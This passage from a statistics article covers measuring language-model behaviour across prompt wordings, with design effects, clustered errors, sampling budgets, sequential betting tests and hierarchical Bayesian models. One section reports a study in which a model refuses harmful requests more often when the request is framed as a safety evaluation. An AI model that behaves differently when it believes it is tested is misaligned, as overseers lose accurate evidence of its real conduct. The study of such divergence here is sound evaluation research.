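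The theorem also fails with six or more wordings if each message has its own wordings. As the number of personas grows, the estimate then converges to the effect of the product plus any advantage the chosen wordings happen to give one message.

The paper's own results show this. With five wordings and five draws of each, the reported power for the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model was 0.47 with 10 personas and 0.49 with 50. Power should be zero with five wordings, so these figures can't come from the two-sided test as the paper describes it, unless the team sampled very few sign patterns. With 1,000 random patterns, a p-value of 5% or less would occur by chance in only about one in twenty cases where all five differences have the same sign.

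If the wordings aren't matched in pairs, a researcher with only five per message can do better with the label shuffle used for free-text answers, applied to whole wordings instead of single answers. Ten wordings can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%.

### How much a shared wording widens the error

The variance of an average over several wordings has two parts. Let B be the variance of the true "yes" rates between wordings, and W the average variance of single draws within a wording. If a researcher samples M wordings and takes R draws of each, the variance of the overall "yes" rate is

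B/M + W/(MR).

More draws per wording shrink only the second term. Sampling wordings and then draws of each wording is called *two-stage sampling*.

The *intra-cluster correlation* ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between wordings, B/(B + W). (Helm and Priebe use the same letter for something else, the share of the wording effect that all personas have in common.) Rewriting the variance in terms of ρ gives

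(B + W)/(MR) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance the average would have if all MR draws were independent. The bracketed term is the *design effect*, the number by which clustering multiplies that variance. Leslie Kish introduced it for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood.

Suppose a model's "yes" rate averages 70% over the possible wordings of a question, with a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings. Then B is 0.01, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and ρ is 0.048. With 1,000 draws, a researcher who ignores the clustering always reports a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the real one depends on how the draws are spread over wordings:

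| Wordings × draws of each | Design effect | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 48.6 | 10.1 points |
| 5 × 200 | 10.5 | 4.7 points |
| 20 × 50 | 3.3 | 2.6 points |
| 100 × 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 points |

With five wordings, the 1,000 draws give about as much precision as 95 independent draws. Even unlimited draws from these wordings would only lower the standard error to 4.5 points. A ρ of just 0.048 has such a large effect because the design effect multiplies it by one less than the number of draws per wording.

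Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, explain that as ρ approaches 0, a few large clusters become as informative as many small ones, and that as ρ approaches 1, only the number of clusters matters.

### Clustered standard errors

A researcher can also estimate the widening from the data, without computing ρ, by using *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that Miller recommends. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. It adds up these products, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error of the average score. If questions in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they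 are unrelated, the products cancel out.

Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, or about 16 per passage. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error of the score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so each problem appears in ten wordings. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which means its 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones.

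The same method works for reworded questions, with each wording or source question as a cluster, but it needs many clusters. It estimates the variation between wordings from the sample, and a handful of wordings usually gives too low an estimate. With five wordings and the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, Miller's formula would give false positives about 15% of the time, even if the wordings' true rates followed a bell curve. With 20 wordings, the rate would be about 7%, though it can be higher in practice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that the usual minimum is about 50 clusters and that tests with 11 to 20 clusters have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%.

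The simplest fix is to compute one average per wording and run a t-test on those averages. The threshold then depends on the number of wordings, not the number of draws. For a single set of five wordings, it is 2.78 standard errors. Unlike the sign-flip test, the t-test can reject the null hypothesis with five wordings, but with so few it relies on the averages following a bell curve, which five averages can't confirm.

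Bootstrapping whole clusters doesn't solve the problem either. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When 40 tasks came from two repositories, only 53% of the 95% intervals contained the true score. When all 40 came from a single repository, none did, because there was only one cluster to resample.

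### A fixed list of wordings, or a sample from many

The standard error should include the between-wording variance only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about other wordings. Suppose a firm uses five approved prompts and no others. Those five are the whole population, so only the draws are random. In the example above, with 200 draws of each prompt, the standard error of the average "yes" rate is then 1.4 points. If the five prompts instead stand in for all the ways a customer might ask, the standard error from the same data is 4.7 points.

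Statisticians call the wordings a *fixed effect* in the first case and a *random effect* in the second. Treating sampled wordings as fixed is an old mistake in psychology. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of a mathematics benchmark, credits Clark with naming it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Psychologists had tested people on a particular list of words and drawn conclusions about language in general, and some of their findings were false positives caused by the words on the list. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers make a similar mistake when they treat a single output as representative of a prompt.

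The same choice arises for benchmark questions. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in a February 2026 publication. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions.

The wordings in the shopper survey are a sample, because nobody is interested in "I'm in the mood to buy trainers" in particular. The personas are a sample too if the firm wants to learn about its customers. Each answer then shares a wording with some answers and a persona with others, which is called *crossed* clustering. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a regression with random effects for both wording and persona, which is similar to the hierarchical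 models used for refusal tests but simpler.

No such statistical model makes simulated shoppers equivalent to real ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from the language model's distribution, but they are not independent in the way different people's answers are. A researcher who counts them as participants overstates the sample size and gets intervals that are too narrow. The results also depend on the language model. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers and the Qwen model of the same size preferred boots, so an estimate from one would be a poor guide to the other, even with a tiny standard error.

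### How many draws of each wording

Researchers have limited budgets, and a new wording usually costs more than another draw of an old one, because someone has to write it and check that it keeps the meaning. Let C be the cost of a wording and c the cost of a draw. With M wordings and R draws of each, the total cost is M(C + Rc). For a budget K, the number of wordings is therefore K/(C + Rc), and the variance of the average becomes

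(B + W/R) × (C + Rc)/K.

Multiplying out the two brackets gives four terms: BC, Wc, BcR and WC/R. Only the last two depend on R. One grows with R and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting BcR equal to WC/R gives R² = (C/c) × (W/B), and since W/B equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, the best number of draws per wording is

R = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) gives this formula for medical trials, where a cluster is a therapy group and the draws are its patients. The formula doesn't depend on the budget, so a larger budget should buy more wordings, with the same number of draws of each.

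The earlier question, with an average "yes" rate of 70%, has a ρ of 0.048, so (1 − ρ)/ρ is about 20. If writing and checking a wording costs 50 cents and a draw from a reasoning model costs 1 cent, the best number of draws per wording is √(50 × 20), or about 32. The table shows what $50 buys.

| Draws of each wording | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 4.6 points |
| 16 | 75 | 1.7 points |
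| 32 | 60 | 1.6 points |
| 64 | 43 | 1.7 points |
| 950 | 5 | 4.5 points |

Halving or doubling the best number of draws per wording makes little difference, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. Candel and van Breukelen suggest planning for the largest plausible ρ, which leads to more wordings and fewer draws of each. The design then achieves the intended precision for any smaller ρ.

If another model writes the paraphrases and nobody checks them, a wording may cost no more than a draw. The best number of draws per wording is then √20, or between four and five. If wordings are free, the formula gives a value below one, so the researcher should take one draw of each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different measurement, the distance between two models' answers.

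The formula minimizes the error of an average over wordings, which is what the shopper survey needs. It is not suited to measuring how much wording matters. That requires at least two draws of each wording, and usually many more, because with a single draw, variation between wordings can't be separated from sampling noise. For comparing two particular wordings, the sample-size formula for two "yes" rates is the right one.

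### What the shopper survey and other experiments found

Helm and Priebe's results for sneakers against boots fit the theory. The table gives the share of runs, each with 50 personas, in which the sign-flip test detected a preference. It leaves out the three smallest Qwen models, which said "yes" nearly every time.

| Model | 5 wordings × 5 draws | 5 wordings × 20 draws | 20 wordings × 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
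| Mistral 3B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 14B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

Quadrupling the number of draws for each of five wordings barely improved the detection rate. Spreading the same number of calls over 20 wordings raised it for all seven models, though only slightly for Qwen3-8B.

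The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. This test should never give a significant result with five wordings, so the two columns for five wordings are suspect. Also, the team wrote only 25 boot messages, so any two runs that use 20 of them share about 16. The last column therefore describes this particular list more than it describes new samples of wordings.

The GSM-Symbolic benchmark provides evidence with fewer complications. It turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model solve 20 variants of each of 250 templates. He then simulated evaluations of 100 problems, spread over many templates or concentrated in a few.

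| Templates × variants | Standard error of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true score | Intervals from bootstrapping templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.6 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.5 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.1 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, even though the real error had more than tripled. With ten templates, a 10-point gap between two models could easily be noise.

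Templates differ in difficulty as well as wording, so ρ is much higher here than is usual for paraphrases. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 from a pilot study of 15 source questions, none of which appeared in the evaluation. At that value, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the error by only about 2%.

The design effect for ten variants per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, which predicts an error 2.8 times as large as with 100 separate templates. The measured ratio was higher, at 3.52, because the 100-template design included a large share of the available templates. At the hardest level, it drew 30 of the 40 in the evaluation pool. A sample that covers most of a population has less sampling error than one from an unlimited supply. The *finite-population correction* accounts for this by multiplying the between-cluster term by 1 minus the share of clusters sampled, which raises the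 predicted ratio to 3.49. For the firm with five approved prompts, which has sampled all its wordings, the correction makes the between-cluster term zero.

Qiu also shows that a high ρ doesn't prove that the clusters are the cause. He grouped the problems in another benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, and got a ρ of 0.40, although the problems had no common source. Once every simulated evaluation had the same mix of subjects and levels, ordinary intervals worked again. A wording experiment has the same problem if each wording is tested on different questions, because a wording tested on harder questions will look worse than it is.

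Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 that one evaluation required, so estimating ρ is worthwhile only if the researcher reuses the estimate or can take it from earlier results.

### Dividing calls among questions, wordings and repeats

Studies of prompt sensitivity usually cover many questions. If the same M prompt templates go with each of N questions, and each combination gets R draws, the variance of the average score for one model is

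Q/N + B/M + I/(NM) + W/(NMR).

Q is the variance between questions, B between templates, and W between draws. I measures how much a template's effect differs from question to question. Repeats reduce only the W term, which adding questions or templates also reduces. A template's overall effect doesn't average out as questions are added, because every question shares it. The effects of paraphrases written separately for each question do average out over the questions.

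*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller version of this formula that also covers the choice of judge models. Messing treats questions and prompts as samples, but treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately.

He tested three ways of allocating a budget of calls on 200 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and compared each estimate with the accuracy according to the answer key. The first plan asked each question three times with a single prompt, and the second asked each question once with a single prompt. The third used a pilot of 30 questions to decide what to add next. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the three prompt terms together for 2.7%, so the third plan added all the remaining questions before adding prompts.

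The plan with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based plan at every budget. At large budgets, the pilot-based plan also had about half the error of the plan with one call per question, but the one-call plan could not use more than 200 calls because there were only 200 questions.

The 2.7% depends heavily on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many answers to it were cut off before they gave one. Including that prompt and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. In a safety benchmark, the prompt's own effect accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of judge model accounted for 44%.

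Messing also shows that more data can make a confidence interval less reliable if it doesn't account for differences between judges and prompts. He had models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one prompt, the 95% intervals were reasonably accurate for 100 pairs, but for 2,000 pairs only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts. Adding pairs narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt, which differed from the average he wanted to estimate.

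Repeats were also a poor use of tokens in an experiment with search agents. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for a model to search the web before answering a question. Each plan used about 34 million tokens:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
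| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Here a "search" is a complete run of four queries, and "several answers per search" means that the model answered repeatedly from the same documents. Setting the temperature to 0 for the answers cut the disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but barely changed the standard error of the comparison (2.38 points against 2.36), because most of the error came from the questions and searches.

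The ranking is less certain in dollars than in tokens. The plan with 446 questions needed 5,435 search requests, while the plan with five answers per search needed 2,128. When Ning and colleagues added a price per search to the recorded model fees, they couldn't tell which of the two plans gave more precision per dollar.

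## Checking the data as it comes in: tests that allow early stopping

The sampling plans so far fix the number of draws in advance. Many researchers instead take some draws, look at the p-value, and take more if it is above 5%. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted adding data until the results looked good.

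Checking the p-value repeatedly and stopping when it first falls below 5% raises an ordinary test's false-positive rate above 5%. When two wordings have the same "yes" rate, the p-value drifts up and down as answers accumulate and eventually falls below 5%. A researcher who stops there reports a difference that would often have disappeared with more answers. The table gives the false-positive rate of a large-sample test, such as the chi-square test, when a researcher checks it at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 5%.

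| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that if you repeat an ordinary significance test as data comes in and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is 100% when there is no limit on the number of looks. Fisher's exact test is cautious, but in simulations by Turner and colleagues it also exceeded its 5% limit under this kind of stopping.

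### Betting against "no difference"

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that a researcher may check at any time. One way to build one is to track the balance of an imaginary gambler who bets that the two wordings differ. The gambler starts with 1 unit. Before each pair of draws, one from each wording, the gambler stakes a fraction of the current balance on a prediction, such as that if the answers disagree, the "yes" will come from the second wording. If the answers agree, the balance stays the same. If they disagree, the gambler gains the stake when the prediction is right and loses it when the prediction is wrong.

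If both wordings have the same "yes" rate, whatever it is, each disagreement is a fair coin toss, as in McNemar's test. The gambler can't expect to gain, so the average balance stays at 1. A large balance is therefore evidence that the wordings differ. For a 5% test, the researcher stops and reports a difference when the balance reaches 20.

By *Ville's inequality*, if there is no difference, the probability that the balance ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so it reaches the threshold of 20 in at most 5% of experiments. To see why, suppose each gambler stops on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the average final balance can't exceed 1. If more than one gambler in twenty stopped with 20 units, those gamblers alone would raise the average above 1.

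The inequality holds for all looks at the data at once, so the researcher can check after each pair, stop because the money has run out, or resume a month later, without planning to in advance. The stake may change from pair to pair and depend on all earlier answers, but the researcher must set it before seeing the next pair.

Koobs and Koning distinguish e-processes that are valid only while the source of the data stays fixed from those that remain valid when it changes. The bet on pairs is of the second kind if the researcher draws both answers in a pair at about the same time. Even if the provider updates the model halfway through, each disagreement is still equally likely to go either way, as long as the two wordings have equal "yes" rates at each moment.

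### The Fisher pair, one pair at a time

The "yes" rate is 0.870 for the undotted question and 0.948 for the dotted one. Only the dotted question gets a "yes" in 0.948 × 0.130 = 12.3% of pairs, and only the undotted question does in 0.870 × 0.052 = 4.5%. The two answers therefore differ in about 17% of pairs, and in 73% of those the dotted question gets the "yes".

The balance grows fastest when the gambler bets a fraction of it equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, here 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. A win then multiplies the balance by 1.46 and a loss by 0.54. Eight wins in a row bring it to 21. With ten losses along the way, the gambler needs 25 wins to reach that balance.

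The logarithm of the balance grows on average by

0.168 × [0.731 × ln(1.463) + 0.269 × ln(0.537)] = 0.0188

per pair. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the expected stopping time is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth rate. Since ln 20 is 3.00, the balance reaches 20 after about 160 pairs on average. (The true average is nearer 170, because the last win usually carries the balance past 20.) A fixed experiment needs about 210 draws per wording for 80% power.

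Stopping times vary widely around the average. Half of the experiments stop within about 135 pairs and three quarters within 210, but a few take much longer. A researcher limited to 210 draws per wording is therefore slightly better off with the chi-square test, which detects the gap 80% of the time.

Ignoring the pairs that agree barely increases the number of pairs needed here. Turner and colleagues derive the bet with the fastest possible growth, which also uses those pairs. For the Fisher pair, it would need about 158 pairs instead of 160.

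### When the gap is unknown

To choose the 46% stake, the researcher has to know the two rates in advance. Suppose the true gap is only half as large, with rates of 87.0% and 90.9%. The dotted question then wins 60% of the disagreements, and the best stake is 20%, with which the test needs about 770 pairs on average to detect the difference. If the gambler keeps staking 46%, the balance shrinks over time even though the wordings do differ. The test would probably never report the difference, although a wrong stake can't raise the false-positive rate.

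One remedy is to divide the starting unit evenly among many gamblers, each of whom assumes a different probability of winning. The total of their balances is still an e-process. Gamblers with bad assumptions lose nearly all their money, so most of the total eventually comes from those with good ones. For the Fisher pair, spreading the unit over all probabilities from 0 to 100% raises the average number of pairs needed from about 170 to about 230, which is more than the fixed experiment needs.

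Learning the bet from the data helps when the researcher has guessed the size of the shift wrongly. A researcher who expects a shift from 50% to 60% would plan a fixed sample of 385 draws per wording. If the true shift is to 70%, the group of gamblers reaches a wealth of 20 after about 110 pairs.

### A few planned looks

Clinical trials have long used *group-sequential designs*, in which the researcher decides in advance how many times to check the data and uses a threshold stricter than 5% at each check, so that the total false-positive rate stays at 5%. With five checks, Pocock's version requires a p-value below 1.6% every time. O'Brien and Fleming's version starts very strict and relaxes later, with thresholds of roughly 0.0005%, 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.3% and 4.1%.

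| Plan for the Fisher pair | Average draws per wording | Maximum | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws | 210 | 210 | 80% |
| Five looks, O'Brien-Fleming | 170 | 215 | 80% |
| Five looks, Pocock | 165 | 260 | 80% |
| Bet with the best stake | 170 | none | 75% by 210 pairs, eventually 100% |
| Bet with a learned stake | 230 | none | eventually 100% |

Checking the data at five planned points reduces the sample size as much as an e-process with the ideal bet, and the researcher knows the maximum sample size beforehand. Planned checks are probably the better choice for a single comparison with a fixed budget. The e-process is more useful when nobody knows how long data collection will continue.

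Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that e-value tests and adaptive designs are formally equivalent. In a two-stage adaptive trial, the first-stage result determines the false-positive rate allowed in the second stage. Suppose a promising first stage raises that rate from 5% to 30%. In betting terms, the balance has grown from 1 unit to 0.30/0.05 = 6 units. The second stage is then a bet of the whole balance, which is multiplied by 1/0.30 to reach 20 if the result is significant at the 30% level and falls to 0 otherwise.

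The all-or-nothing bet has more power because it uses the whole 5% false-positive allowance. But if the result falls just short of significance, the balance is zero and no later data can raise it. A gambler who stakes a fraction might end the day with 12 units, which is not significant, and can continue the next day. Staking a fraction doesn't use the whole allowance, though. With the 46% stake and a limit of 210 pairs, the false-positive rate is only about 3%.

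### Stopping because the wordings are alike

An e-process against exact equality can show that two wordings differ, but not that they are equivalent. The balance may be low because the wordings are alike, the stake was too large, or there were too few pairs. With a suitable stake and unlimited draws, the test will flag almost every edit, as other tests of exact equality do.

A *confidence sequence* solves both problems. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) constructs one for the difference between two "yes" rates. The method runs a separate bet against every possible value of the difference: one against a difference of 0 points, one against 1 point, and so on. After each block of draws, it keeps the values whose bets are still below 20. In at least 95% of experiments, the true difference remains in the set from the first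 draw to the last.

The researcher can stop for a difference once the set excludes zero, or for equivalence once it fits inside the equivalence margin.

At the sample size it is tuned for, a typical confidence sequence extends about 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many draws for the same width. When the "yes" rate is near 50%, a confidence sequence for the difference between wordings can't fit within ±10 points before about 460 draws per wording, even if the two samples have identical "yes" rates. A fixed-size equivalence test can show equivalence within that margin from about 135 draws per wording.

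Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* needs fewer trials on average but requires two exact hypotheses. After each trial, it updates a ratio of how well the two hypotheses explain the data so far, and it stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse, tests a pass rate of 90% against one of 80%. With error rates of 5% and 10%, it gives a sample size of 109 trials for a fixed test, and an average for the sequential test of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, since Wald's own approximation gives about 54 trials in either case, or about half the fixed number. The test compares one pass rate with a target, and the example involves no rewording.

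### Has the model changed?

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to compare two models. Both models answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network trains on earlier batches to find score patterns that distinguish the two models, then bets that those patterns will hold in the next batch.

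The team fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least changed versions within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. They ran that check 24 times per model, so each model had at most one false alarm, which is fairly weak evidence about the exact rate.

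To avoid flagging trivial changes, they added a tolerance, which shrinks every payout so that the balance isn't expected to grow unless the two score distributions differ by more than a set amount. In one experiment, they based the tolerance on how far Llama 3's translation scores moved when the prompt included worked examples, then tested whether another model, Aya-23-8B, differed from Llama 3 by more than that. The average score was 0.168 for Llama 3 with the simple prompt, 0.177 with examples and 0.297 for Aya. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

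This resembles a paraphrase baseline, but worked examples add information, so they are not a rewording. The team used them only to set the tolerance. The same test would work on two wordings sent to one model, with the tolerance set using harmless paraphrases.

### Choosing the next question

A researcher can also use the data as it comes in to decide what to ask next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 95%. They keep a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate, which narrows as answers arrive. They then send the next call to the prompt whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the count. A prompt that has passed 3 times out of 10 needs no more calls, because its pass rate is almost certainly below 95%.

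| Benchmark | Prompts | Result of choosing adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (which of two models gives the better answer) | 80 | More than 50% fewer calls |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 15 | 43–44% fewer calls, averaged over ALFWorld and GAIA |
| GAIA (questions that need web search) | 27 | See ALFWorld |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 100 | No real gain at a 95% threshold |

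The adaptive method's savings are measured against asking every prompt in turn. On JailbreakBench, the model refused nearly everything, and most prompts needed many calls to decide whether their refusal rate was above 95%, so the method could skip few calls. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54–84% of the calls there too.

Repeated calls also changed the results on GAIA. A single run at temperature 0 passed 17 of the 27 questions, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6.

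Kher and colleagues point out that their probabilities remain valid however they allocate the calls. They are valid in the Bayesian sense, meaning they correctly combine the prior assumptions with the data. This kind of validity doesn't limit false positives as Ville's inequality does, so a researcher who stops at a favourable moment can be wrong more than 5% of the time for some true pass rates.

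Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use confidence sequences to estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions without asking them all. They predict from older models' results how likely the new model is to get each question right, and use these predictions to choose which question to ask next. They tested several rules for making this choice on simulated models with 500 questions, and stopped once the confidence sequence was narrow enough. No rule was best in every case, and picking questions at random was often competitive.

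Random choice does well partly because it avoids a problem with rules that rarely pick some questions. Answers to those questions must be weighted heavily to keep the estimate unbiased. One such answer could then lose the gambler's whole balance, so every stake has to be small and the balance grows slowly. The method also assumes one recorded answer per question, which leaves out sampling noise.

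Neither study tested rewording. Their prompts were different questions, and Kher and colleagues treat them as independent, which would be a poor assumption for several wordings of one question. Zhou and colleagues come closest to a search for bad wordings. Their auditor looks for groups of inputs on which a model performs below a target. It may choose each group after seeing all earlier results, and it bets that the model will fail there. In their experiments, this sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations. An auditor could search for a damaging wording in the same way, but finding one would not show how much wording matters on average.

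### Betting on draws or on wordings

Draws of the model's answer to one wording are independent, so when comparing two particular wordings, the gambler can bet on every pair of draws. A claim about wording in general, or about two messages that each have several wordings, needs a different bet because the draws are clustered by wording.

In the sneaker survey, both messages advertise the same product. Suppose "yes" rates average 70% and vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five wordings per message, the two averages will typically differ by about 6 points by chance. A gambler who bets on single draws will profit from that gap and, with a well-chosen stake, reach a wealth of 20 after about 700 pairs. Ville's inequality still holds, but for the hypothesis that these ten wordings give equal rates, which is false and doesn't matter to the firm.

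The fix is to place one bet per pair of wordings, on which message gets the higher "yes" rate. Each bet can at most double the balance, so a gambler who fixes the favoured message in advance needs at least five pairs, all won, to pass 20. A gambler who doesn't know which message will win must split the starting unit between the two and needs at least six, the same minimum as the two-sided sign-flip test. Drawing more answers to each wording makes the winner of each bet clearer but doesn't increase the number of bets.

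In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) bet at this level when they compare a model before and after further training, because each observation is a fresh paraphrase. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark for models that read stock charts, also includes a test that bets on whole blocks of related answers.

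## Paired refusal tests: Bayesian models with an answer rate for each wording

A safety test typically sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it refuses. If the model refuses more often when the prompt mentions a test, the count overstates how safely it behaves with ordinary users. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested for this by putting one of three sentences before the same request. The sentence described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request.

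They took 20 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to harmless, and wrote two paraphrases of each. They combined every paraphrase with every framing and drew seven answers per combination, one at temperature 0 and three each at 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 840 answers per model. Another model, which didn't see the framing sentence, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

The study covered six models, including two versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, a base version and an instruct version that was trained further to follow instructions.

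| Refusal rate | Safety evaluation | Live user | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 instruct | 59.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| OLMo 3 base | 25.7% | 36.4% | 25.7% |

The instruct version refused 11.8 percentage points more often under the evaluation framing than under the standalone one. The refusal rate rose for 12 of the 20 requests, fell for three and stayed the same for five (p = 0.007, Wilcoxon signed-rank test on requests).

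This is decent evidence that the sentence changed refusals, but not that it changed them more than any other rewording would. Burnat and Davidson averaged over the two paraphrases and left the comparison between framing effects and paraphrase effects for future work. They also used only one sentence per framing, and the evaluation sentence mentions safety as well as testing.

### One rate for each wording

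A *hierarchical model* can measure how much wording matters in general. It has one level for the draws of each wording and another for the wordings themselves:

1. Each wording j has its own rate of "yes" answers, or of refusals, θ_j.
2. The rates come from a common *Beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ, and its concentration κ determines how tightly the rates cluster around μ.
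3. The number of "yes" answers in n_j draws, y_j, follows the binomial distribution, like heads from a coin that lands heads with probability θ_j.

In symbols,

θ_j ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ) and y_j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j).

The variance of the rates between wordings is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), and the total variance of a single draw is μ(1 − μ). The between-wording share of the total variance is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ = 1/(κ + 1). With μ = 0.7 and κ = 20, ρ is 0.048 and the rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the example used for the sampling budget.

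A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible different values of μ and κ are before the experiment. It combines the prior with the data to get the *posterior*, which describes how plausible those values are afterwards.

### Shrinkage

Suppose that μ = 0.7 and κ = 20, and that one wording gets 4 "yes" answers in 10 draws. The posterior for its rate is another Beta distribution, with mean

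(μκ + y)/(κ + n) = (14 + 4)/(20 + 10) = 0.60.

The other wordings count as 20 extra draws, 14 of them "yes". They raise the estimate from the observed 40% to 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 77%. Statisticians call this pull towards the common mean *shrinkage*, or *partial pooling*.

The pull makes sense because ten draws at a rate of 70% have a standard error of 14.5 points, while the wordings' true rates differ by only about 10 points, so much of the gap between 40% and 70% is probably chance. With more draws, the model gives more weight to the wording's own data.

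| "Yes" answers | Observed rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 45% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 41% |

Kher and colleagues, whose adaptive sampling the previous section described, estimate each prompt's rate separately and leave hierarchical models to future work. They found a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one harmful prompt in JailbreakBench less than 2% of the time. That rate is probably too extreme to be noise, but separate estimates can make the worst wording look worse than it is. If a model refused each of 100 wordings 95% of the time, and a researcher sampled 20 answers to each, the lowest observed refusal rate would be 80% or less in about four experiments out of five.

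### The probability that wording effects are small

The posterior gives the probability that every tested wording has an answer rate within a chosen margin of μ, such as 10 percentage points. To estimate it, software draws thousands of sets of values for μ, κ and all the θ_j from the posterior, then calculates the share of sets in which every θ_j lies within 10 points of μ.

The same draws also give predictions for wordings that nobody has tested. With μ = 0.7, the probability that a new wording's rate lies within 10 points of the average depends on κ:

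| κ | Standard deviation between wordings | Probability of being within 10 points |
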